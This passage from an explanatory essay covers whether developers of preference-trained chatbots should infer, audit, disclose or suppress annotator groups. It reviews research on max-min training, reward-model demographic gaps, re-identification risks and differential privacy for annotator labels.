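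Mukherjee and colleagues built a common taste into both tests and told the program which group each simulated annotator belonged to. A developer with real data would have to find the 1 per cent first. Collecting more data from small groups might help more than a better formula. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes choosing whom to ask next by how much the answers would improve welfare across groups, but that also requires some idea of who is in which group.

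### Different chatbots for different people

Max-min training still produces one chatbot for everyone. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that this is the wrong aim. A chatbot trained on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist, and a few thousand annotators represent billions of users. If the chatbot adapts to each user instead, people with unusual preferences get better answers and nobody else gets worse ones. Max-min training can't guarantee this, because a single chatbot has to trade off one group's preferences against another's.

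Gârbacea answers several objections. One is that most users are already satisfied. Gârbacea replies that they have never tried anything better, and that high average satisfaction can hide the people whom the chatbot serves badly. Another is that preferences are too unstable to learn. Gârbacea thinks that some, such as a preferred style or level of expertise, are fairly stable, and that a good system would treat these differently from passing moods. A third is that society can't hold developers to account if every user has a different chatbot.

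Gârbacea's answer to this last worry is "bounded personalization". Tone, length, format and technical level can vary freely, because they mostly affect the user. Value-laden and sensitive topics need safeguards such as user control. Factual accuracy and protection from harm must stay the same for everyone. *Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws. Like Gârbacea, it accepts the complaint about averaging, but it puts much more weight on the fixed rules. It would allow adaptation only above a non-negotiable floor, which it acknowledges would exclude a vast range of preferences people actually have.

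As evidence of better service, Gârbacea cites a gain of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model can use examples from a particular user. This gain supports adapting to a known person, but it is little evidence about groups that a model has inferred from annotators. Gârbacea also wants users to be able to read, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. A latent vector would not meet this requirement, because its numbers have no stated meaning. Gârbacea treats manipulation and the inference of private traits as serious but manageable risks.

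### Whether a small or accidental group gets a veto

The max-min rule does not weight groups by size, so a group of three annotators can influence training as much as a group of three thousand. The smaller group may be an artifact of the clustering. The rule can also prioritize a group by mistake if a badly estimated reward model makes that group look worse off than it is.

The rule can also favour the majority over the minority. In the 60/40 example, a chatbot that gives answer A with probability p brings the majority an average benefit of p and the minority 10(1 − p). Ignoring the penalty for changing the chatbot, the rule maximises the smaller of these benefits by setting p to 10/11, so the chatbot gives A about 91 per cent of the time. The majority gains little from either answer, so it counts as the worst-off group. The average benefit across both groups is about 0.9, compared with 4.0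 if the chatbot always gave B.

The data don't determine even this answer, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. If the developer adds 10 to both of the majority's scores, the max-min rule gives B every time, but if the developer adds 10 to both of the minority's scores instead, it gives A every time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves more generally that, under weak assumptions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores ranks answers in the same order for every set of scores that fits the choices. The paper concludes that the average is the natural rule and that max-min isn't well defined.

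Defenders of groups can drop the max-min rule and keep the groups. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure each person's benefit against a chatbot that picks between two answers at random, so the arbitrary constants cancel. The developer then maximises total benefit subject to a limit on how much any group may lose. In the 60/40 example, random picking gives the majority 0.5 and the minority 5. If no group may lose more than 0.3, the chatbot gives B 80 per cent of the time, and the minority gains 3. The tightest possible limit brings back the max-min rule, which here means tossing a coin.

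A developer can also make a group's influence depend on its size, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) notes that the behaviour of such methods depends strongly on which rule the developer chooses. No rule can make a group real if it arose by chance, so the developer also has to check that the groups predict picks that weren't used to form them.

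### Whether choices show how much people care

The example assumes that the minority's benefit is 10, which a record of picks can't show. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that no algorithm can always recover the answers' average benefit, even with two annotators, two answers and unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons can't always reveal even which answer has the higher average benefit. A critic could fairly object that the case for groups depends on a number nobody can observe.

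Both proofs concern pooled data without annotator IDs, so supporters can cite them as a reason to keep the IDs. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that many repeated choices by one person would reveal how strongly that person feels, provided that people choose less consistently when they care less. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that a developer who can match each choice with just one other by the same annotator can partly correct the training for differences between people.

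But this works only for fairly weak preferences. In the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator with a 5-point preference makes an unexpected pick about once in 150 comparisons, and one with a 10-point preference about once in 22,000. No dataset has enough picks from one person to tell these two annotators apart. An annotator may also be consistent because they work carefully rather than because they feel strongly. Asking people to rate answers, as PRISM did, gives more direct evidence, although people use rating scales differently. Even if the developer could measure how strong preferences are, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

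A better training method can also recover some of the lost benefit without any groups. Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. They measure benefits on a scale from 0 to 1, and β measures how closely people's choices follow those benefits. Ordinary RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, which can grow exponentially with β when training must keep the chatbot close to its starting point. Nash learning, an alternative, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in more than half of head-to-head comparisons. Its distortion is about β/2, and no method can guarantee a lower one when each person supplies one comparison.

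On that scale, the 60/40 example has a β of 10, so Nash learning guarantees about a fifth of the best possible average. This is much better than the guarantee from ordinary RLHF, but it leaves plenty of room for improvement by a method that uses more information about the annotators.

### Serving a group without recording who is in it

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train a small set of reward models without annotator IDs. For every pair of answers, the share of models that score one answer higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. In the 60/40 example, models carrying 60 per cent of the weight would favour A and the rest would favour B. The developer trains a chatbot on each reward model and can then let users pick one, show them several answers, or choose a chatbot at random. A user who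 picks a chatbot knowingly discloses a preference, unlike an annotator whom a model has sorted into a group.

The method also offers some protection against fringe views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the reward models that disagree most with the population and still match the annotators' shares fairly well. But the guarantee is weak on divisive questions, where every possible model disagrees with many people and a model that looks like an outlier may represent the minority the developer wanted to serve.

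Siththaranjan and colleagues also avoid IDs. Their reward model learns a range of scores for each answer, and the developer can judge answers by the low end of the range. They tested this on Anthropic's HH data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model any record of which instruction the annotators had followed. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Using the low end of the range reduced this to 13 per cent and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by only two points.

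Without IDs, though, these methods can't show whether the same people lose out each time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many populations fit the same pooled data. To find out who loses out, a developer needs to link each annotator's picks, at least for a while. Max-min training needs the group assignments only until it ends, so the developer could then delete them.

### What would make this view right or wrong

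The case for keeping groups holds only if annotators who disagree with the majority once tend to do so again. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from disagreement that arises when annotators have to pick an answer without a clear preference. PRISM's annotators often contradicted themselves on similar prompts, so some apparent groups may well be due to chance. A developer can test for this by shuffling the annotator IDs and sorting them into groups again. If the original groups predict later picks no better than the shuffled ones do, they aren't worth keeping.

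For groups to help, the minority must also have more at stake, or at least something at stake that averaging would miss. If preferences are spread evenly around the average, the sign estimator can recover the direction of the average without groups. It fails in the 60/40 example, where it would return the majority's preference. Nobody has shown how often real disagreements resemble that example. Many may be about length and tone, which users can set by asking.

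The experiments so far can't settle the matter, because the max-min and SharedRep tests used simulated groups whose preferences the researchers chose. A fair trial would train group-based and group-free methods on the same choices from real annotators, then ask people from each group how well the chatbots serve them. If letting users choose a few settings worked as well, developers would have little reason to infer annotators' groups.

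## The case for auditing and disclosing the groups

A developer who never trains on annotator groups may still have good reason to look for them. An ordinary reward model serves some annotators worse than others, and the developer can't correct this without knowing which. The developer can look for groups and check how well the model serves each one without sharing the results outside the company. Disclosing the groups needs a separate justification, though people who argue for auditing often argue for disclosure too. A disclosure can't be taken back, and its value depends on who receives it.

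One reason to audit annotator groups is that a majority vote can hide how much individual annotators disagree with it. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared individual annotators' labels with the majority vote. In a dataset of texts labelled for emotion, 27 of the 82 annotators had low agreement with the majority about which texts expressed disgust (kappa below 0.3). Agreement was also very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators in a sentiment dataset.

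Demographics explained little of this. In the sentiment dataset, White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. That difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. Gender and political affiliation made no significant difference. A developer who checked only these three traits would miss most of the annotators whom the majority vote represents badly. Developers might find them by grouping annotators by their choices.

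### The steps of an audit

The auditor first has to choose the number of groups. For each candidate number, they fit the groups several times from different random starts, then check how well the groups predict held-out picks and whether the runs agree. Raw agreement can overstate how stable the groups are, because two runs that each split the annotators into random halves will still agree about half the time on whether two given people belong together. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, so agreement on 80 per cent of pairs of people scores only 0.6 here. If the groups change a lot with the random start, the auditor should try fewer groups or conclude that there are none worth reporting.

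Next, the auditor compares the groups with traits that some annotators have volunteered. Suppose 100 people in each of two inferred groups say whether they are religious. If 60 in one group are religious and 40 in the other, Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), is 0.2. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 0.5% of the time. With only 10 volunteers in each group and the same proportions, V is still 0.2, but chance would produce such a gap more than a third of the time.

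Groups are coarse, so a latent vector can contain information about religion even if the groups don't correspond to it. To check, the auditor trains a classifier to predict each trait from the vectors of some volunteers and tests it on other volunteers. If the same person's choices appear in both sets, the classifier may succeed by recognising the person. The classifier also has to do better than always guessing the most common answer. If 70 per cent of volunteers are Christian, a classifier with 70 per cent accuracy may have learned nothing.

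The auditor then looks for the people whose choices the reward model fits worst. For each inferred group and each volunteered trait, the auditor measures how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the annotator picked, using only picks that weren't used to form the groups. This rate can be low because the model reflects the group's preferences poorly, or because the group's members contradict themselves, which no model can predict. Training a second reward model on that group alone helps distinguish the two. If the second model predicts the group's held-out picks no better than the first, and the group has supplied enough data, inconsistency is the more likely explanation.

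Finally, the auditor corrects for the number of tests. Testing nine traits in each of nine models takes 81 tests, and about four will have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0006.

### An audit of nine reward models

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) examined which demographic groups' choices nine public reward models matched worst. They used the PRISM dataset, whose participants had volunteered their demographic traits, and converted its ratings into pairwise comparisons between answers. For each group, they calculated how often each model preferred the same answer as the group's participants. They then measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement, and tested whether agreement differed between groups by more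 than chance.

The table shows the range of gaps across the nine models. Its last two columns show how many models have a published p-value below the usual threshold and how many have one below the Bonferroni threshold.

| Trait | Gap, in percentage points | Models below 0.05 | Models below 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 8 | 8 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 8 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 9 | 6 |
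| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 8 | 5 |
| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 | 7 | 5 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 4 | 3 |
| Employment | 1.3–5.3 | 8 | 1 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 4 | 1 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 2 | 0 |

Of the 81 tests, 58 pass the usual threshold and 37 pass the stricter one. Most of the results for religion and location remain under the stricter threshold, while most of those for employment do not.

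The size of a gap is, on its own, weak evidence of a real difference between groups. Li and colleagues list ten religious categories but only three genders, and the best and worst of ten groups will differ more by chance than the best and worst of three, especially if some groups are small. One model had a 10-point gap for religion with a p-value of 0.22, so chance could easily explain it. The p-values are also probably too small, because the tests seem to treat every pair of answers as independent evidence, although a single participant supplied many pairs and four ratings of one prompt produce six pairs. An auditor could avoid this problem by shuffling the trait labels among participants, keeping each person's answers together, and seeing how often a gap at least as large appears.

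Li and colleagues also tried to narrow the score gaps between groups in two of the models. They had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then trained the reward models to score those answers more equally. Across the nine traits, the average gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for the other. But the second model's score on a test of difficult chat comparisons fell from 84.9 to 73.9, and its safety score from 92.7 to 87.5. The method also relies on GPT-4o to imitate each group, and the answers it gives as a Muslim, for example, may differ from those that Muslim annotators prefer.

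### Describing the preferences in words

An auditor who finds a badly served group still has to work out what its members want, and can't read this from a latent vector. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that describes preferences in ordinary language:

1. An embedding model turns each of two answers into a list of numbers, and a program subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, re-expresses the difference using 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair.
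2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match the feature.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

On average across five datasets, the features captured 84 per cent of the improvement over guessing that was possible with the full embeddings, and 67 per cent of the improvement that a trained reward model achieved. Two runs on Anthropic's HH data with different random starts gave closely matching features, but these captured only 30 per cent of the reward model's improvement, so an audit of HH by this method would leave most of what the reward model learned unexplained.

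Some of the findings are useful even without grouping annotators. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, often because visitors preferred an answer with harmful content. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46 per cent on a safety test, up from 9 per cent, and did no worse on other tests.

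Community Alignment has annotator IDs, so the researchers could also measure how much each preference varies between people. Annotators differed most over whether they wanted paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but the researchers estimate that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. A developer can act on this by offering a formatting setting, which carries little risk.

Even this preference varied with age, gender and education. In all, the researchers found 17 cases in which the effect of a feature differed by age, country, gender, education or politics. They corrected for the number of features but not for testing five traits. Correcting for all of the roughly 155 tests would leave 11 of the 17 cases.

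Readable descriptions can also mislead. Community Alignment's annotators strongly disfavoured answers that stressed environmental sustainability, although 75 per cent of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One user had asked for elegant clothes for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. An auditor who named a group from the feature alone would have wrongly described its members as caring little about the environment.

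### Who should learn the results

Annotators have the strongest claim to know that a developer may sort them into groups, and they need to know before they accept the work. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) recommends telling annotators in advance about risks and about how the developer will store and publish their data, particularly if it includes sensitive information. The developer could disclose the use of inferred groups in the same notice.

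It is less clear that a developer should later tell each annotator which group they are in. Annotators could then contest mistakes, but the developer would have to keep a file linking people to groups. Díaz and colleagues describe a hypothetical dataset whose makers deliberately keep no link between annotators and their responses. This protects the annotators but prevents them from withdrawing their data later. Annotators who know their group might also start to pick the responses they think its members are supposed to pick.

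People who use a dataset want to know whose judgments they are training on. Prabhakaran and colleagues make three recommendations to dataset makers:

- release each annotator's labels separately, preferably without names;
- include demographic information when they can do so responsibly;
- document how they recruited annotators and assigned work to them.

If a dataset follows the first recommendation and includes annotator IDs, anyone who downloads it can cluster the annotators, so releasing it in effect discloses the groups. If it also follows the second recommendation, they can check whether the clusters match religion or ethnicity.

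Documentation gives dataset users less detail but reveals less about annotators. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises them as descriptions of a dataset's language, the kinds of text it contains, and the backgrounds of its writers and annotators. A short version of 60 to 100 words can go into any paper that uses the data.

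CrowdWorkSheets covers annotation in more depth, with questions on defining the task, selecting annotators, choosing a platform, analysing the labels and releasing the data. Dataset makers have to state, for example, whether they looked for patterns of disagreement and whether annotators can withdraw. Neither tool has an entry for inferred groups, but the question about disagreement would be a sensible place to report them.

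Developers may not fill in such forms unless someone requires it. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 research papers. Papers reported annotators' ages for 7.3 per cent of tasks published from 2022 to 2025, gender for 8.3 per cent and political orientation for 0.7 per cent. These figures were higher than in the previous four years, when none exceeded 1 per cent. But the researchers found no evidence that a reporting checklist introduced in 2022 had caused a substantial immediate improvement, and overall reporting rose more slowly afterwards. They want more disclosure for subjective tasks but warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive data they don't need.

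A regulator needs enough detail to check a developer's claims, including how many groups the developer tried and which tests found nothing. An average score is insufficient because it can hide biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but prefer gender and occupational ones, and that the two tendencies cancel out in an overall score. Different tests for the same bias also gave conflicting results, so a developer could publish only the most favorable one.

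A regulator with results from several companies could also see patterns that no single company would notice. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' opinions with those of different demographic groups and found that the order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. If the same groups rank last in every company's model, people in those groups can't get better service by switching to another chatbot.

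The public needs much less detail. A page giving the number of annotators, how the company recruited them, the size of each group and how well the model fitted each one would be enough for most users. Publishing descriptions of what each group prefers is riskier, because readers may mistake a quirk of the prompts for a fact about people, as discussed in the sustainability example.

### Whether an audit needs the data it should protect

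The main objection to auditing is that a company can't check whether its model neglects Muslim or disabled annotators without finding out who they are, so it would have to collect more sensitive data in order to protect people from its misuse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real preference datasets usually don't record these traits, which is why they used PRISM.

But much of an audit can be done without data on annotators' traits. Annotator IDs are enough to find stable groups and to see whose choices the reward model fits worst. Prabhakaran and colleagues needed only these IDs to find the 27 annotators who disagreed with the majority about disgust. The objection applies when the auditor wants to know whether a badly served group shares a protected trait. There are several ways to do this with less sensitive data.

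The simplest way to audit the groups is to ask annotators to volunteer background information. A few hundred volunteers may be enough to detect a moderate association between group and background, but people who fear discrimination may be the least likely to come forward, so the results can miss the populations that matter most. In small teams, researchers may also know and record details that a person did not volunteer. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, had nine annotators, eight of whom volunteered background information. The research team filled in the ninth person's details from its own knowledge.

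Annotators can also give their traits to an outside custodian instead of the developer. The developer sends the custodian the annotator IDs and group assignments, and the custodian returns only a summary of how traits and groups are related. This hides each annotator's traits from the developer only if the custodian controls what the developer can request. If the developer requests the number of Muslims in a group, then requests it again with annotator 212 removed, a lower second count reveals that annotator 212 is Muslim.

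In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried replacing annotator IDs with survey answers. They trained a model to predict how offensive individual annotators would find a text, on a scale from 0 to 4. Each annotator had rated about 20 texts and answered questions about their background and experience online.

| What the model knew about the annotator | Average error |
|---|---|
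| Nothing | 0.88 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Online experience and opinions | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.69 |
| Race, social media use, and whether toxic posts are a problem | 0.79 |

Questions about online life were as useful as the full set of demographic questions. A developer could learn much about why annotators disagree without asking about sexual orientation or religion, although the three-question version still includes race.

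The survey answers may not fully replace IDs. Adding IDs to the text made this model's predictions slightly worse, but Fleisig and colleagues think this may be because language models make poor use of arbitrary codes. An earlier system that used IDs and demographics had an error of 0.61 on the same data.

The answers also nearly identified individual annotators. The dataset had no annotator IDs, so the researchers created one for each distinct set of answers, and fewer than 9 per cent of these sets belonged to more than one annotator. Anyone who knew a person's answers could probably find that person's ratings. The three-question version is safer because an average of 31 annotators shared each combination of answers. But the standard deviation was 142, so a few combinations must have been very common and many were probably rare.

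### How published results can expose annotators

Publishing an audit can reveal a lot about individual annotators even when the audit uses little sensitive data. Suppose a company reports results for 49 annotators by two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. That makes 30 combinations, or cells, with an average of 1.6 people in each. If people fell into the cells at random, about ten would be alone in theirs. Splitting each cell by two inferred groups would raise that to about 22.

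When a cell contains one person, its average is that person's record. If the table shows that Asian women under 30 picked the secular answer in every pair, and the team had only one such member, her colleagues know how she chose without needing her annotator ID or access to the raw data.

Small cells appear in published papers. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) gives the percentage of its crowd annotators who speak each language. The figures fit a pool of about 405 people, so each of the nine languages listed at 0.25 per cent, including Gaelic and Afrikaans, had one speaker. Another row at 0.25 per cent is labelled "CONSENT_REVOKED", so someone who had apparently withdrawn consent is still counted in the table. A list of languages does little harm by itself, but the same row in a table of preferences would reveal one person's opinions.

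Dataset makers can reduce the risk by publishing less detail. GENDIS leaves out its annotators' sensitive characteristics because there were only three people per country, though it reports that each country's team had one man. In their invented example, Díaz and colleagues merge demographic categories until no annotator is unique and require researchers to explain their purpose before receiving the data. A developer can also withhold any cell below a minimum size and report each trait separately instead of in combination. Even then, readers can sometimes recover a missing cell by subtracting the others from a published total.

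A minimum group size also hides the smallest groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 50 annotators because they had too little data, which excluded two Middle Eastern annotators, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander annotators and the only non-binary one. A minimum set to protect privacy would have excluded them too. A developer could show results for such small groups to an outside auditor in confidence, but two people's choices reveal little about anyone else's. Recruiting more annotators from these groups would make the results safer to publish and more informative.

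## The case for suppressing the groups

To find annotators whose preferences a model poorly reflects, an auditor needs a file that links each person's choices and groups people by outlook. A manager could use much the same file to find workers with unwelcome opinions, so people who favour suppression conclude that developers shouldn't create it at all. If the file doesn't exist, it can't leak, a court can't order a company to hand it over, and a platform can't use it to drop workers who disagree with a client. A promise to use the file only for audits protects workers less well, because the company may change its policy or owner and still have the file.

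Even routine labelling can produce sensitive data. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investment advisers who label a chatbot's recommendations. Their choices can reveal their own strategies, financial goals and appetite for risk.

Most training doesn't need annotator profiles either, since standard methods ignore who made each choice. On this view, anyone who wants to keep annotator IDs should first show that they bring a benefit that methods without groups can't match. Experiments with groups, most of them on simulated annotators, haven't shown this yet.

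### Removing annotator IDs

The simplest way to suppress the groups is to delete the annotator IDs, so that nobody can tell which picks came from the same person. Annotator 212's ten comparisons together gave odds of 209 to 1 in favour of group A, but a single pick of a blunt answer gives only 2.7 to 1.

Deleting annotator IDs leaves the rest of each record in place, and some of what remains can link the same annotator's records again. Fleisig and colleagues used survey answers to rebuild a nearly unique code for most annotators. Prompts can also link records. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives an invented example in which a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area, diagnosed with Parkinson's two years earlier, asks about changing drugs. Even without an ID, that record could only describe very few people.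 Deleting IDs therefore works best when annotators judge prompts that the developer supplies, and when the published file is in random order and has no timestamps or written comments.

If a developer removes annotator IDs only from the public version, the developer and the labelling vendor still hold a file that could leak. To get the full benefit, both have to delete their copies of the IDs, which they can't do until they have finished checking the quality of the work.

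### Publishing only aggregates

A developer can also publish totals instead of individual choices. If 100 annotators judge the same pair, the file might record only that 60 preferred the first answer. An ordinary reward model uses only these totals, so withholding the individual choices doesn't affect its training. But anyone who wants to cluster the annotators no longer has their individual records.

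The method helps little when each pair has only one judge, as in almost all of PRISM, because the total is then that person's choice. Even when each pair has many judges, readers can sometimes recover a single choice by subtraction, as they can with the small cells in an audit.

### Training a trait out of the vectors

A developer who personalises a chatbot must keep the latent vectors, but may be able to remove one trait from them. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this in recommender systems, which suggest films or music. These systems store a list of numbers for each user that works much like an annotator's latent vector. An outsider who obtains the lists can train a classifier to guess users' gender or age from them.

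RAID first trains the recommender in the usual way. It then looks at how the vectors of each class of user, such as men and women, are distributed, and computes a compromise distribution that lies as close as possible to all the classes. Further training minimises

recommendation error + η · Σᵢ W(Pᵢ, P*)²

Here Pᵢ is the distribution of vectors in class i, P* is the compromise, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the vectors would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant η sets how strongly the classes are pulled together. Once the distributions coincide, a user's vector no longer helps a classifier predict the user's class. The method also keeps the compromise from becoming too compact, because giving all users nearly the same vector would remove information about their tastes as well as their gender.

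On MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, a classifier predicted gender from the original vectors with a balanced accuracy of 70 to 75 per cent, depending on the recommender. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies for men and women, so random guessing gives 50 per cent. After RAID, the classifier did no better than random guessing. Recommendation quality fell by about 6 per cent on average across four datasets. Removal wasn't always complete; with one recommender trained on music data from Last.fm, accuracy for gender fell only from 73 to 64 per cent.

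The method leaves three gaps in annotators' protection. To remove gender or religion from the vectors, the developer first has to collect that sensitive data about some people. Each trait also needs its own penalty, so a trait that nobody thought of stays in the vectors. Finally, the annotators' original choices are still in the file, and anyone who has them can train a new encoder without the penalty.

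RAID doesn't remove the inferred groups themselves either. Suppose that 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B are religious. After training, the vectors would no longer reveal who is religious, but they could still reveal who prefers blunt answers, because most of that preference is unrelated to religion.

### Adding noise to each label

Differential privacy is a limit on how much any one record can affect the result. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, apply it to annotators' labels. A training method M satisfies their definition if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single label, and for any set S of possible results,

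P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger protection. At an epsilon of 1, changing one label can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny probability δ that the limit fails.

The oldest way to do this is randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys. Before a label leaves the annotator's device, a program keeps it with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise reverses it. When ε is 1, the program keeps 73 per cent of the labels and reverses the rest. Anyone who sees a label in the file can't be sure that the annotator chose it.

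The developer knows the flipping rate and can correct for it in the totals. If group A picks the blunt answer 80 per cent of the time, the noisy file shows 64 per cent, and the developer recovers the true rate as

(0.64 − 0.27) / (1 − 2 × 0.27) ≈ 0.80

This correction makes randomised response usable for training, but a developer who has annotator IDs can build the same correction into a mixture model and still sort annotators into groups.

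In the example, the noise brings the rates of blunt picks in groups A and B closer together. The last column of the table shows how many noisy labels from a typical member of A provide as much evidence of membership as ten clean ones.

| Epsilon per label | Labels flipped | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0% | 80% | 30% | 10 |
| 2 | 12% | 73% | 35% | 18 |
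| 1 | 27% | 64% | 41% | 49 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 57% | 45% | about 180 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 51% | 49% | about 4,300 |

At an epsilon of 1, each label carries about a fifth as much information as before. Ten labels now give odds of only about 3 to 1 on an annotator's group, but 49 bring the odds back to roughly 200 to 1. The noise may therefore be enough to protect someone who made 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM. But the HH annotators made nearly 1,500 each on average, so even if only one comparison in thirty set a blunt answer against a gentle one, a typical annotator would still reveal their group.

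### Protecting everything one person gave

Together, the 49 labels overcome the noise because the guarantee covers each label separately. Epsilon adds up across a person's labels, so 49 labels with an epsilon of 1 each have a combined epsilon of 49. The corresponding limit on the odds is e^49, a 22-digit number that is too large to be a useful limit in practice.

User-level privacy applies the same definition to two datasets that differ in all of one person's labels. It directly limits what anyone can learn about that person's group. If an observer starts with even odds that the person belongs to a particular group, seeing the result can't raise those odds above e^ε to 1, however many labels the person gave. At a user-level ε of 1, the observer can be at most 73 per cent sure that annotator 212 belongs to A.

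The obvious way to protect all of a person's labels together is to divide epsilon by the number of labels and use randomised response on each. With 49 labels and a total epsilon of 1, the program would flip 49.5 per cent of them, leaving hardly anything to learn from. Zhang and colleagues show that the error of this method grows with the square root of the number of labels per person, so asking everyone for four times as many labels doubles the error, although more data ought to reduce it.

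Their alternative adds the noise during training. The program computes each annotator's average gradient, which is how that person's labels, taken together, would change the reward model. It discards annotators whose gradients are unlike most of the others, averages the remaining gradients and adds random noise to the result. Since the remaining gradients are close together, no single annotator can move the average far, so a little noise is enough to hide anyone's contribution. Quadrupling the number of labels per person should halve the error.

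The developer must keep the annotator IDs until training ends, because the program needs them to combine each annotator's labels. This is a drawback for people who want the file deleted. The developer also holds the true labels, as in any system that adds noise during training. Researchers call this the central model of privacy. In the local model, noise is added before the developer sees the data. Central privacy protects annotators from people who examine the finished reward model, including those who attack it to extract training data, but not from the developer, a thief who copies the original file or a court that orders its release.

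Chowdhury and colleagues protect only the label, arguing that prompts usually come from public collections. But PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, which would remain exposed if only the labels were protected. Cho and Sun protect the whole record, including the prompt, both answers and the label. But their guarantee applies to one record at a time, so someone who contributes fifty records has much weaker protection than someone who contributes one.

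### What the protection costs in accuracy

With randomised response, the cost is a smaller effective dataset. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, prove that n noisy labels are worth about

n × ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))²

clean ones. At an epsilon of 1 this is 21 per cent of n, so the 169,352 comparisons in HH would be worth about 36,000. No method can do fundamentally better with labels that have this much noise, since they also prove a matching lower bound for strong privacy.

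They tested the method by training a one-billion-parameter chatbot on 38,821 comparisons from HH. The table's third column shows the result of applying their formula to that number, and the last shows the chatbot's win rate on held-out comparisons.

| Epsilon per label | Labels flipped | Worth in clean labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | about 100 | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 38% | about 2,300 | 55.4% |
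| 2 | 12% | about 22,500 | 60.7% |

The chatbot had a win rate of 53.8 per cent before any preference training, so at an epsilon of 0.1 the labels were useless. Direct preference optimisation without privacy reached 70.4 per cent. The gap between 70.4 and 60.7 overstates how much the noise lowered the win rate, because the private chatbot was trained with a different, more cautious method, which the researchers didn't run on clean labels.

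User-level privacy reduces performance more. Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots to summarise Reddit posts, using 1,800 simulated users with 50 labels each. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those of the chatbot before preference training. At an epsilon of 3, every private method had a win rate below 50 per cent, so training made the chatbot worse. When epsilon was raised to 8, the win rate of their method with the smaller of two language models rose from 39 to 63 per cent.

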